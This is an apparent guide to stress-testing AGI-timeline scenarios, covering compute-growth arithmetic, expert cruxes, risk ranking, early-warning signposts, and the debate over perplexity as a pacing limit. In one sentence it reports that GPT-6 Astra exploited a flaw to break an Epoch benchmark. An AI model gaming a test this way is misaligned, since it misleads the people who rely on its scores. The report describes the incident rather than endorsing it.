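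Whether the year AGI arrives is a load-bearing assumption depends on the decision. A legislature considering whether to fund any preparation at all might do the same thing whether AGI came in 2027 or 2030. The year is load-bearing for an agency that finishes its testing capacity in 2029, because the capacity would be ready two years late if AGI came in 2027 and a year early if it came in 2030.

### Load as a calculation

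To negate a numerical assumption, the team replaces the number with another plausible one. Suppose the scenario's author thinks that automating AI research will take a training run 100 times larger than today's largest. If training compute grows by a factor g each year, it has multiplied by g^t after t years. It therefore reaches a multiple R of today's level after

t = ln R / ln g

Epoch AI estimates g at 5 for frontier language models, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6. Other growth rates are available, and an author could easily pick the wrong one.

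| Growth per year | What grows at this rate | Years to 10 times | Years to 100 times | Years to 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | Frontier training compute, top of the interval | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 5 times | Frontier training compute, central estimate | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 4 times | Frontier training compute, bottom of the interval | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 3.3 times | The largest single data centre, whose record capacity Epoch AI finds doubling every seven months | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
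| 2.5 times | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

If training runs grow fivefold each year from December 2026, the hundredfold run arrives in autumn 2029, in time for the scenario. Using either end of Epoch's interval shifts that date by less than six months. If training runs could grow only as fast as chip sales, the run would arrive at the end of 2031, after the scenario's horizon. So the statistical uncertainty in the trend matters much less here than the possibility that the trend breaks.

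Halving the growth rate from 5 to 2.5 multiplies the wait by ln 5 / ln 2.5, or 1.76, for every R. The delay in years therefore grows with the distance to the milestone, from 1.1 years for a tenfold increase to 3.2 years for a thousandfold one. The same growth assumption can be much more load-bearing late in a scenario than early in it.

The calculation can also show that a vulnerable assumption matters little. One of the most foreseeable failures in the scenario is that training runs stop getting longer, which Epoch AI expects around 2027. Growth in training compute would then fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless developers added chips faster. If growth slows after one more year at the old rate, the hundredfold run takes 1 + ln 20 / ln 3.6, or about 3.3 years, a delay of roughly six months.

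### What the calculation leaves out

Scenarios usually depend on what AI can do, which improves partly because developers use compute more efficiently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The estimates behind that central figure range from no improvement to 50-fold.

Let a be this yearly gain. If a stays the same while growth in compute falls from 5 to 2.5, the capability that the scenario expects after 2.9 years arrives after

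t = 2.9 · (ln 5 + ln a) / (ln 2.5 + ln a)

years. With a = 6, that is 3.6 years, so the slowdown costs nine months instead of the 26 months in the simple calculation. With a = 50, it costs only five.

This formula is itself based on the assumption that algorithms will keep improving at the same pace when compute growth slows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Earlier research had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient in using training compute between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular inventions by removing them from small models, but these accounted for less than a factor of ten.

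Most of the gain that could be reconstructed came from changes that help more at larger scale. The main one was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a lenient error threshold, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Without growing compute, developers would have seen far less benefit from the same invention. The evidence is limited because the largest models tested had only 29 million parameters and the period studied ends before reasoning models appeared.

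Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build this dependence into a model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure an AI agent's capability by its task time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the agent completes at a given success rate. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that the horizon at 50 per cent success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

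In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic quality. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas may get harder to find over time. After a short adjustment, the growth rate of algorithmic quality becomes a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If experiments and training keep their shares of total compute, the time horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of total compute, so halving compute growth also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Algorithmic progress therefore doesn't offset a slowdown in compute growth in this model, and the delay in the example returns to the full 26 months.

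| What happens to algorithmic progress when compute growth falls from 5 to 2.5 times a year | Years to the same capability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| There was none to begin with | 5.0 | 26 months |
| It continues at 6 times a year | 3.6 | 9 months |
| It continues at 50 times a year | 3.3 | 5 months |
| It slows in proportion to compute | 5.0 | 26 months |

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's forecast of its spending on compute, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. The model projects that AI agents will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. It projects that they will reach an 80 per cent success rate seven years later than the simple trend implies, because more of the progress towards that harder milestone has to happen after spending growth slows.

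The forecast also provides the event that the vulnerability test requires. Growth in compute could slow simply because a leading developer follows its own plan, without a war or a market crash. The slowdown hasn't started yet. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in November 2026 Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Since a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year, even OpenAI's rate implies compute growth of more than fourfold a year. The team also shouldn't negate the assumption by supposing that growth stops altogether, because, as Epoch AI points out, the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending on them stayed flat.

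The model has limited empirical support. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which used the same algorithms at several sizes. The relationship between compute and time horizon was close to what the model predicts but levelled off somewhat at the high end, and they do not consider the evidence decisive.

The model also excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. This makes the model least reliable near the outcome of a scenario about automating AI research. A team that uses the 26-month figure should therefore add "more compute is necessary for faster algorithmic progress" to its list of assumptions.

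### How a paradigm assumption can move a scenario by decades

No comparable formula exists for assumptions about the paradigm, but published disagreements between experts roughly indicate how load-bearing those assumptions are. In their review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues identify three "cruxes", questions whose answers change the forecast date.

The capability crux is whether developers can reach AGI by scaling up existing methods. Supporters of this view point out that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude and that models have acquired a broad range of abilities as they grew. They see no reason in principle for the pattern to end at any particular scale. Critics argue that current systems lack a model of the world and a grasp of cause and effect, and that high-quality public text will run out between 2026 and 2032. Some add that current systems cannot invent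 the architecture that would replace them, so people would have to do it. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect the resulting models to score higher on benchmarks, so their performance on unfamiliar tasks would be more informative.

The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would change the economy. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which suggests adoption could be fast, and very capable systems might solve many of the problems that usually slow it. But regulation, liability, public opposition and the time it takes to build robots and factories could slow it down. American manufacturing took two to four decades to show the productivity gains from electricity.

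The takeoff crux is how quickly AI would improve once it reached human level at key tasks. Some expect gradual improvement over years, with visible effects at each stage. Others think automated research could compress years of progress into months or weeks, inside a company and out of public view. A third group expects a decade or more between automated research and superintelligence because of shortages of hardware, data or ideas.

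Sarma and colleagues combine these answers into four positions. The table condenses theirs and takes the economic sceptics' date from elsewhere in the review.

| Position | Capability | Diffusion | Takeoff | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Current architecture is enough, with incremental improvements | Probably rapid | AI-driven research speeds it up | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
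| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | Scaling continues, but AGI needs targeted innovations | Uncertain | Gradual | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | Deep learning reaches fundamental limits and AGI needs a new paradigm | No view given | Too early to ask | 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | Progress may be fast | Slow | May happen in laboratories without reaching the economy | 2040s or later, for economic transformation |

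A scaling maximalist and a paradigm-shift advocate at the sceptical end have timelines that differ by at least two decades. More than one column changes between their rows, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single assumption. But on the sceptical view, the question of takeoff doesn't arise until someone has found the new paradigm, so the disagreement about capability accounts for most of the gap. Negating "current methods are enough" could delay the example scenario by twenty years, whereas halving the growth of compute delayed it by about two.

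The economic sceptic's row shows that an assumption can be load-bearing for one outcome but not for another. Slow diffusion would hardly affect a scenario that ends when AI companies automate their own research, because that can happen before most businesses have changed anything. In a scenario about mass unemployment, the speed of diffusion might be the most load-bearing assumption.

These dates are good only for rough comparisons. Sarma and colleagues describe the positions as ideal types, and many experts hold a mixture of them. Language models also drafted most of the review from the lead researcher's outlines. The human team checked and revised the drafts, correcting invented citations and overstated claims. They noticed no consistent bias, though they acknowledge that different models may share blind spots. The table is a synthesis of published opinion, and a team that needs a firmer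 number for a paradigm assumption will have to build its own model. That is also risky, because the results may be sensitive to the inputs, as they are in AI 2027's model.

### Ranking by risk

If too many assumptions pass both tests, Dewar and colleagues recommend ranking them by risk, which they define roughly as importance multiplied by the probability of failure within the horizon. Here, importance can be how long an assumption's failure would delay the outcome. The probabilities in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

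| Assumption | Delay if it fails | Probability of failure | Risk | Risk if delays beyond 2030 do not count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods are enough to automate AI research | 20 years | 10% | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Training compute keeps growing 5 times a year | 2.2 years | 50% | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Training runs keep getting longer | 0.5 years | 80% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The fourth column shows how sturdy the forecast is, and the paradigm assumption ranks first there despite its low probability. The agency's decision runs only to the end of 2030, about 1.2 years after the scenario's date for automation. Delay beyond 1.2 years makes no further difference to that decision, so the last column counts at most 1.2 years of any delay. The paradigm assumption ranks last in that column.

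The ranking therefore depends on the chosen time horizon as well as the probabilities, which is a good reason not to cut the list early. Dewar and colleagues are as reluctant to shorten the list here as in step 1. If a team must do so, they recommend removing pairs, each made up of an assumption and one event that could break it. Choosing which pairs to cut by probability is risky. In the case of the Army's deployment in Europe, it might well have led a team to drop the disappearance of the Soviet threat and keep watching for an invasion.

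### How far experts can supply the probabilities

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would develop by the end of 2025, in a survey run by AI Digest and analysed by Epoch AI. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
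|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
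| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks but badly on revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the correct total at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to grow two- to threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even threefold growth from the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

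This matters for step 2 because many assumptions about cost depend on revenue. At the start of 2025, these forecasters would probably have overestimated the chance that AI companies would soon run short of money for chips. They were also unusually optimistic about AI progress, so a panel of more typical experts might have made a larger error.

Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value. For revenue, only 57.7 per cent of these ranges contained it, compared with a respectable 70 to 87 per cent on the other six questions. However, each question has only one outcome, so a single surprising result can fall outside nearly everyone's range.

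Step 2 requires probabilities of events, and the survey tested few of those. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in four areas, one of which OpenAI later removed. The median forecasts for the other three were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for model autonomy, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts had an average squared error of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time. This gives no evidence that the forecasters were skilled, though three questions are far too few to show that they weren't.

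All these forecasts were made about a year ahead, but the example scenario runs for four years. Evidence on longer forecasts is less encouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts'. They also cite a tournament in which skilled forecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion.

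A team can rely less on such numbers by working out what probability would change the ranking. Using the full delays from the risk table, the paradigm assumption outranks the compute assumption if it is more than about a ninth as likely to fail, since 2.2 / 20 is 0.11. If the team gives the compute assumption a 50 per cent chance of failing, the threshold is 5.5 per cent. People who disagree about whether current methods have a 10 or 40 per cent chance of falling short can still agree that the chance exceeds 5.5 per cent. If they disagree about that too, both assumptions should go forward to step 3.

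## Step 3: designing signposts that can show an assumption is failing

After step 2, the team has a short list of assumptions and the events that could break each one. In step 3, it decides how to tell that one of these events is coming. This is difficult for assumptions about AI because most measures are noisy and many come from companies with an interest in the result.

### What a usable signpost needs

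Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to be both unambiguous and genuine, and they expect ambiguity to cause more trouble. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, illustrates the problem. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, after which many leading models scored in the high 80s. A team using MMLU to watch for a plateau in AI would have seen one, but the test may have had little room left, since human experts score only about 90 per cent. Before adopting a measure, the team should ask what else could produce the same reading.

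A genuine signpost cannot be faked. Sarma and colleagues describe two cases that came close to fakery. OpenAI funded the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the model Meta released.

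A signpost also has to appear early enough for the team to act on it, and the measure itself causes some of the delay. Suppose a figure covers one quarter and is published two months after the quarter ends. A change at the start of the quarter then becomes visible five months later. If the team waits for a second bad quarter to be sure, the delay is eight months.

Finally, Dewar and colleagues want planners to name who will monitor each signpost and check that the monitoring is feasible. The best monitor may be outside the planners' organisation. The Army's doctrine writers, for example, relied on intelligence agencies to follow foreign technology.

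In AI, the developer is often best placed to observe a signpost. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much an outsider can learn and report. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

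Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures for public tracking: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. A team that relies on these figures depends on the company's continued cooperation, so it should also have a signpost it can check without the company's permission.

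### Finding candidates

The simplest way to find a signpost is to work backwards from the failure and ask what would have to happen first. Dewar and colleagues take an example from Peter Schwartz, who had worked on scenarios at the oil company Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field off Norway, and the investment made sense only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet Union to 35 per cent of their oil and gas markets, and prices could drop sharply if they abandoned that limit.

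Shell's planners reasoned that this would take a thaw in relations, that a thaw would follow Soviet economic reform, and that reform would need leaders. They therefore listed people who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. Shell got its warning in 1985, while the 35 per cent limit was still in force, when Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

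In 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a more systematic way to design signposts for AI. They call their early-warning milestones "artificial canaries", after the birds miners used to detect bad air. The organisers first ask experts which milestones lie between current AI and the outcome of concern. The experts then draw a causal map, with an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first would help bring about the second. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a candidate canary, because reaching it would make several others easier.

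For example, suppose experts draw such a map for the scenario in which AI does most AI research by 2030. They might draw arrows from "agents reliably notice their own mistakes" to "agents finish month-long projects", "agents run experiments unsupervised" and "agents review each other's research". If "agents remember earlier projects" has only one outgoing arrow, noticing mistakes is the better canary because it has three.

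Canaries are signs that progress is coming, but a team testing this scenario also needs signs that progress is stalling. The team can get these from the same map by attaching a date to each milestone. For example, if no developer has reached the canary by the end of 2027, that counts against the assumption that current methods are enough.

The map contains only the routes its experts thought of. Developers may also reach an outcome without passing a milestone that experts considered necessary. For example, a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 without the general intelligence that some researchers had expected chess to require.

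### A template

Writing each signpost in the same form makes gaps easy to see. The entries below are examples for the government agency from step 2.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The compute used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year through 2029 |
| Way it could fail | Investors refuse to fund the 2028 data centres |
| Measure | Capital spending that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together plan for the coming year |
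| Threshold | The planned total is lower than the current year's |
| Date | Check after each quarter's results until the end of 2028 |
| Source | The companies' quarterly reports and calls with investors |
| Owner | A named economist at the agency |

The form also exposes weaknesses in published triggers. Sarma and colleagues propose one trigger, the automation of more than half of AI research, that has a threshold but an incomplete measure, because half of the research could mean half of the working hours, tasks or code. Their other example, AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, needs a success rate, because an agent that finishes half of such projects may be far from finishing nine in ten.

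Their table of indicators is more useful as a design, because each row connects something observable to a question on which experts disagree:

| What to monitor | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| Results on reasoning tests designed to defeat memorisation | Whether current methods are enough for AGI |
| Share of AI research tasks that AI automates, and its part in new research directions | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
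| Productivity, and adoption beyond pilot projects | How fast AI changes the economy |
| Cost of training runs, and whether capability still rises with compute | Whether scaling brings diminishing returns |
| Evaluations of abilities relevant to national security | Whether knowledge is turning into operational ability |

The table has no thresholds, dates or named monitors for individual rows. A team could take measures from it, but would have to fill in the rest of the template itself.

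Dewar and colleagues also warn against signposts for irrelevant detail. In one of their examples, the Army has to clean up after a nuclear accident and stops being mainly a fighting force. A nuclear engineer would want to monitor the reactor, but the Army's planners only need to know that such an accident is plausible and might require their help. Similarly, a team worried about an earthquake halting chip production in Taiwan can track chip deliveries without monitoring fault lines.

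### Evidence for and against

Often no single event settles whether an assumption is failing. One Army 21 assumption would fail if the United Nations took over America's role in global stability. Dewar and colleagues point out that a UN intervention in one conflict would not show this had happened. Even interventions in all of the next seven conflicts would leave some doubt.

Each intervention is therefore a corroborating instance, which adds to the evidence that the assumption is weakening. A conflict in which the United States stepped in instead would be a countervailing instance. The team has to judge what combination of the two amounts to a clear indication, and should do so before the instances occur, when nobody knows which kind they will be.

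Suppose a scenario assumes that investors will keep paying for larger training runs. A cancelled data centre is evidence that the assumption is failing, while a new loan for another data centre is evidence that it still holds. Some projects fail even in a boom, so a team that records only cancellations will eventually collect enough to look alarming.

One assumption usually needs several signposts, partly because it can fail in several ways. Planned capital spending might reveal that investors are losing interest, but it would give little warning of a war that cut off the supply of chips. A team can also leave some signposts unmonitored until others change. For example, it might start paying for detailed satellite monitoring of construction sites only after the companies' spending plans had fallen.

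### How much one signpost can prove

Suppose a team gives an assumption a 20 per cent chance of failing. The assumption's signpost appears 70 per cent of the time when the assumption is failing and 20 per cent of the time when it is not.

In a hypothetical set of 100 assumptions like this one, 20 are failing and 80 are sound. The signpost fires for 14 of the failing assumptions and 16 of the sound ones, so 14 of its 30 firings are correct. One firing therefore raises the probability of failure from 20 per cent to about 47 per cent, which leaves the assumption slightly more likely to be sound than failing.

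Several signposts are easier to combine using odds (the probability that the assumption is failing divided by the probability that it is sound). The odds start at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If the signposts are independent, each one that fires multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375.

| What the team observes | Odds of failure | Probability of failure |
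|---|---|---|
| No reading yet | 0.25 | 20% |
| One signpost fires | 0.88 | 47% |
| Two fire | 3.06 | 75% |
| Three fire | 10.72 | 91% |
| One fires and one stays silent | 0.33 | 25% |
| One stays silent | 0.09 | 9% |

Using several signposts works better if the team waits for more than one to fire before reacting. With three independent signposts of this quality, waiting for any two to fire catches 78 per cent of failures and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of sound cases, which is better on both counts than relying on one signpost. Adding signposts does not help if the team reacts whenever any of them fires, because false alarms become more common. With five, at least one gives a false alarm 67 per cent of the time when the assumption is sound.

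If a stricter threshold makes a single signpost fire in 40 per cent of failures and only 5 per cent of sound cases, one firing raises the probability of failure to 67 per cent. But the team misses the other 60 per cent of failures, so it may want a loose threshold for calling a meeting and a strict one for spending money.

The team can estimate the false-alarm rate by applying the signpost's rule to past years in which the assumption held and counting how often it would have fired. The rate of missed failures is harder to estimate and is mostly a matter of judgment, because when an assumption has never failed, the team has no past failures to test the signpost on.

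### Why AI indicators are seldom independent

The jump from 47 to 75 per cent depends on the second signpost being independent of the first. Both can respond to the failure itself, but they are not independent if something else can also set off both.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a possible example. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon began growing 40 per cent faster that October. Epoch regards the two findings as consistent and notes that the accelerations roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

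The two measures may agree because AI progress accelerated. But reinforcement learning works best on tasks with answers a computer can check, and benchmarks contain many such tasks. Both measures could therefore have accelerated even if progress on work that is harder to check had not. In that case, the second measure would add little evidence beyond the first.

Leaked test questions can also raise several scores at once. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in MMLU 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test in training. Financial indicators also share causes. A rise in interest rates could reduce both capital spending and the value of AI companies without any change in the technology.

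Suppose, as a simple model, that the second signpost copies the first half the time and is otherwise independent of it. If both fire, the probability that the assumption is failing rises to 55 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if the signposts were fully independent. If the second always copies the first, the probability stays at 47 per cent, the same as after one firing, and further copies don't raise it. The team should therefore choose signposts that would go wrong for different reasons, such as a benchmark result and a count of chips delivered.

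### Perplexity and the problem of gaming

In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that AI companies could use to set shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually occur have probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

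perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss that developers reduce in pre-training, so either can be calculated from the other. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

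In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, is that loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

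Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a model never produces the letter Z and so gives zero probability to any token containing one. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler versions might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices.

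The third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, so the signpost would change the behaviour it was supposed to monitor. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of producing models that depart from human intentions.

Perplexity can also mislead without any cheating, because it depends on how the text is split into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 480. If the passage has 200 tokens, the perplexity is exp(480/200), or 11.0. If the same passage is split into 210 tokens and the total loss stays the same, the perplexity falls to 9.8, even though the model predicts the text no better. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compares 19 models from five families and finds that differences in tokenisation can change perplexity by up to 21.6 per cent. Normalising for tokenisation can correct this. Larsen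 and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of test data.

People try to fake a higher or lower reading on a signpost depending on what follows from it. A company wants its model to look weaker when it faces a limit and stronger when it is raising money. The same perplexity figure could therefore be reliable in one exercise and worthless in another.

Whether a signpost is useful also depends on which assumption the team is testing. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's perplexity figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A team that watched only perplexity would have concluded that progress had stalled, even though reasoning models were improving quickly. Perplexity is a reasonable signpost for the narrower assumption that pre-training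 keeps getting better. Even for that assumption, the team should interpret the figures with care, because OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

### Should a signpost trigger a response automatically?

Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for reassessment but warn against trip wires. These positions are consistent because a trip wire commits people to a particular response, while a reassessment trigger commits them only to think again.

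They note that policy did not change dramatically after any single AI milestone, and they also give several reasons for caution. Capability thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and when AI crosses one, people dispute what it means. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

But the history they cite could equally support committing in advance. Perhaps AI passed professional examinations without much effect on policy because no government had said beforehand what it would do. People who decide afterwards can easily find a reason why the threshold did not matter. Competing companies have a further reason to commit, since each may be willing to slow down only if the others do.

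Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit even though they think companies could game it. They expect people to notice flagrant gaming and improve the standard over time. They also want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, though Pachocki's proposal does not name one. They support the limit partly because they think slowing AI is already a good idea, so a limit that takes effect too early would do little harm. Someone who thinks a needless slowdown would be very harmful would need a more reliable signpost.

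OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have called for a similar commitment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want companies to agree on limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. This puts the burden on the developer that wants to proceed, rather than on whoever wants it to stop.

The earlier arithmetic can help a team decide how much to commit. Let C be the loss from responding when the assumption is sound, and L the loss from not responding when it is failing. Responding is worthwhile if C/L is less than the odds of failure. After one firing the odds are 0.88, so C must be less than about nine-tenths of L. After two independent firings, C can be up to three times L. A team can therefore commit to a response with a small C after one firing and save one with a large C for stronger evidence.

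Even a commitment to reassess can be specific. The agency could require its director, within 30 days after the signpost is triggered, either to change the 2029 date for its testing capacity or to explain in writing why that date should stand. This leaves room for judgment but makes the signpost harder to ignore.

### Saying in advance what would change a verdict

A scorecard from mid-2026 shows how to make such a commitment about a judgment. It grades eight predictions from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027. The scorecard rates three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and it lists the evidence that would change these grades.

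The grader marked as wrong the prediction that openly available models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret algorithms. The grader estimated that the best open models were only three to six months behind. The verdict would change from "wrong" back to "open" if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two model generations in a row.

Both parts of this rule are worth copying. The threshold is far enough from the current reading that ordinary fluctuations won't change the conclusion, and requiring a second generation prevents one unusual release from deciding it. A signpost needs a similar rule for switching off, or the team may continue its response after the assumption holds again.

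The rule still does not specify how to measure a lead in months, and the same person wrote it, takes the readings and grades the results. One reader also objected that the prediction was not clearly wrong, because open models remained well behind the frontier. The grader had anticipated a narrower reading, in which only the very best models stay proprietary, and accepted that this remained true. But the essay's case for guarding AI secrets depended on the broader claim, so the grader assessed the broader claim. A team that has not settled the exact wording of its assumption will have the same argument when its signpost is triggered.

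## Signposts for paradigm, compute and cost, with current readings

The nine signposts below are for the agency in the running example, which relies on a scenario where AI systems do most AI research by 2030. Three track the paradigm, three track compute and three track cost. The thresholds are proposals for this example, and the organisations that publish the measures have not endorsed them. An organisation with a different decision or planning horizon would need different thresholds.

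The agency would also need fresh readings, because they go out of date within months. In the early-2026 review by Sarma and colleagues, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert reasoning in many subjects, was 37 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for its new model Claude Fable 5.2. The model could use tools, which may explain part of the rise. An agency that had set a threshold of 60 per cent and checked it once a year could have learned of the change months late. Sarma and colleagues warn that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that annual assessments are too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s. The readings here are the latest available in early December 2026, and the agency should replace them every quarter.

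### Gains on unfamiliar work

The scenario assumes that more compute, spent on current methods, keeps improving performance on tasks unlike those in training. Most benchmarks test this poorly because developers can train on similar problems. Epoch AI instead gave six models tasks from its own research and graded the results against the standard it expects of employees. In results published on 17 November 2026, no model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is therefore a poor guide to how well a model does this kind of work.

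The proposed threshold is crossed if there is still no model that meets the employee standard on any task by the end of 2027. Training compute will have grown about fivefold by then if the trend holds. Under the scenario, models would have only two or three years left to go from failing every task at one research group to doing most AI research. That would be a good reason to move the scenario's date, though it would not prove current methods inadequate.

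The index is still useful for comparison. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points, five above the previous record and above the earlier trend for reasoning models. If the index keeps rising while the work test stays at zero, progress may be concentrated in the kinds of task found in benchmarks. If the best index score is also below 180 at the end of 2027, the slowdown is probably more general, since scores for models without reasoning rose by six points a year.

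Epoch's work differs from research inside an AI company. Its newer benchmark InnovationEval tests the automation of AI research more directly, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises the result so far as "not yet". Models can also exploit flaws in a test, as GPT-6 Astra did when it found a way to break Epoch's board-game benchmark. Even if an improvement is valid, the agency can't tell from it alone whether extra compute or better algorithms caused it. To separate the two, it would need results from models that share a method but differ in size, and developers rarely release those at the frontier.

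### How training effort divides

A scenario that extends recent progress may assume that reinforcement learning keeps giving large gains cheaply, as it did while it took little compute. To see when the cheap gains must end, let P be the compute spent on pre-training and R the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Multiplying R by ten multiplies the total by

(P + 10R) / (P + R)

If reinforcement learning uses a hundredth as much compute as the rest of training, as was typical before reasoning models, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the total by only 9 per cent. If the two are equal, the same increase raises the total 5.5-fold, which is more than a year's growth at the current trend. The proposed threshold is therefore the point at which reinforcement learning takes half of a leading model's training compute.

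This signpost has no current reading, because leading developers don't routinely publish the split. Anthropic has proposed publishing how it divides its compute, and the agency could ask it to include this figure. Until then, a rough substitute is the number of tokens a model uses to complete a fixed set of tests, which the benchmarking organisation Artificial Analysis publishes. Reinforcement learning helps partly by teaching models to use longer outputs productively, so a sharp rise in tokens would suggest that developers are achieving gains this way.

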